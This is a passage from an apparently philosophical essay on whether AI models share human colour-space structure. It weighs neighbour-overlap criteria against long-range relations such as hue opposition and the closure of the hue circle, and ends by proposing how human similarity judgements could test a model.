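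Just-noticeable differences give us a reason to ignore some mismatches. If the 120 hues in the swapped circle are so close together that nobody can distinguish a hue from its neighbour, nobody could notice the swap. On this account, disagreement about neighbours matters only down to the limit of discrimination. If a model separates thousands of nearly identical reds, a low overlap at the finest scale would be weak evidence that its colour space differs from ours.

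### What the long distances add

Large differences may not be sums of small ones. People might judge how different red and green are by comparing them directly, regardless of how many just-noticeable steps lie between them. Two people could then have the same just-noticeable differences but different long-range similarities, and a structuralist who counts those similarities would say that their experiences differ.

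Opposition between hues is one long-range relation that a neighbour criterion doesn't measure. In the circle of twelve, each hue is opposite the hue six steps away. In the cut line, the hue furthest from any given hue is always at one of the ends. Only hues 6 and 7 keep the same furthest hue, even though the neighbour overlap is 0.92. If part of what red is like comes from being opposite green, most of the hues have lost something that neighbour overlap doesn't measure.

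The closure of the circle is another. Someone who moves from red through yellow, green, blue and purple comes back to red, but on the cut line the same journey ends as far from red as possible. By Kleiner's test, the circle and the line also differ considerably in how far relations alone can determine which hue is which. The twelve-hue circle, like the circle of months, has 24 rearrangements that preserve every distance. The line has only two, and its end hues have roles that no hue in the middle shares.

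On Fleming and Shea's whole-structure view, these differences should affect every colour experience. Their instantiated-relations view is less demanding, but it doesn't give neighbours extra weight either. Someone looking at red berries among green leaves experiences two hues that are far apart, and on this view the distance between them would matter.

For hue, a criterion that includes long distances seems better than one based on neighbours alone. The match need not be exact, because people's own colour spaces differ, but a system that put red and violet furthest apart should not count as having the human hue circle. A single correlation over all distances is not enough either, since a high correlation can hide fine disagreements that people would notice. The gLocal method changed the broad arrangement of images while keeping most nearest neighbours, which shows that researchers can adjust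 local and global structure partly independently.

Studies of convergence help researchers choose a criterion, but their main results compare models with each other. Two models could agree about every distance while both, unlike people, place red closer to green than to orange. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. To test whether a model shares human colour structure, researchers would need people's judgements of both near and distant pairs of colours, and would have to report the agreement for each separately.
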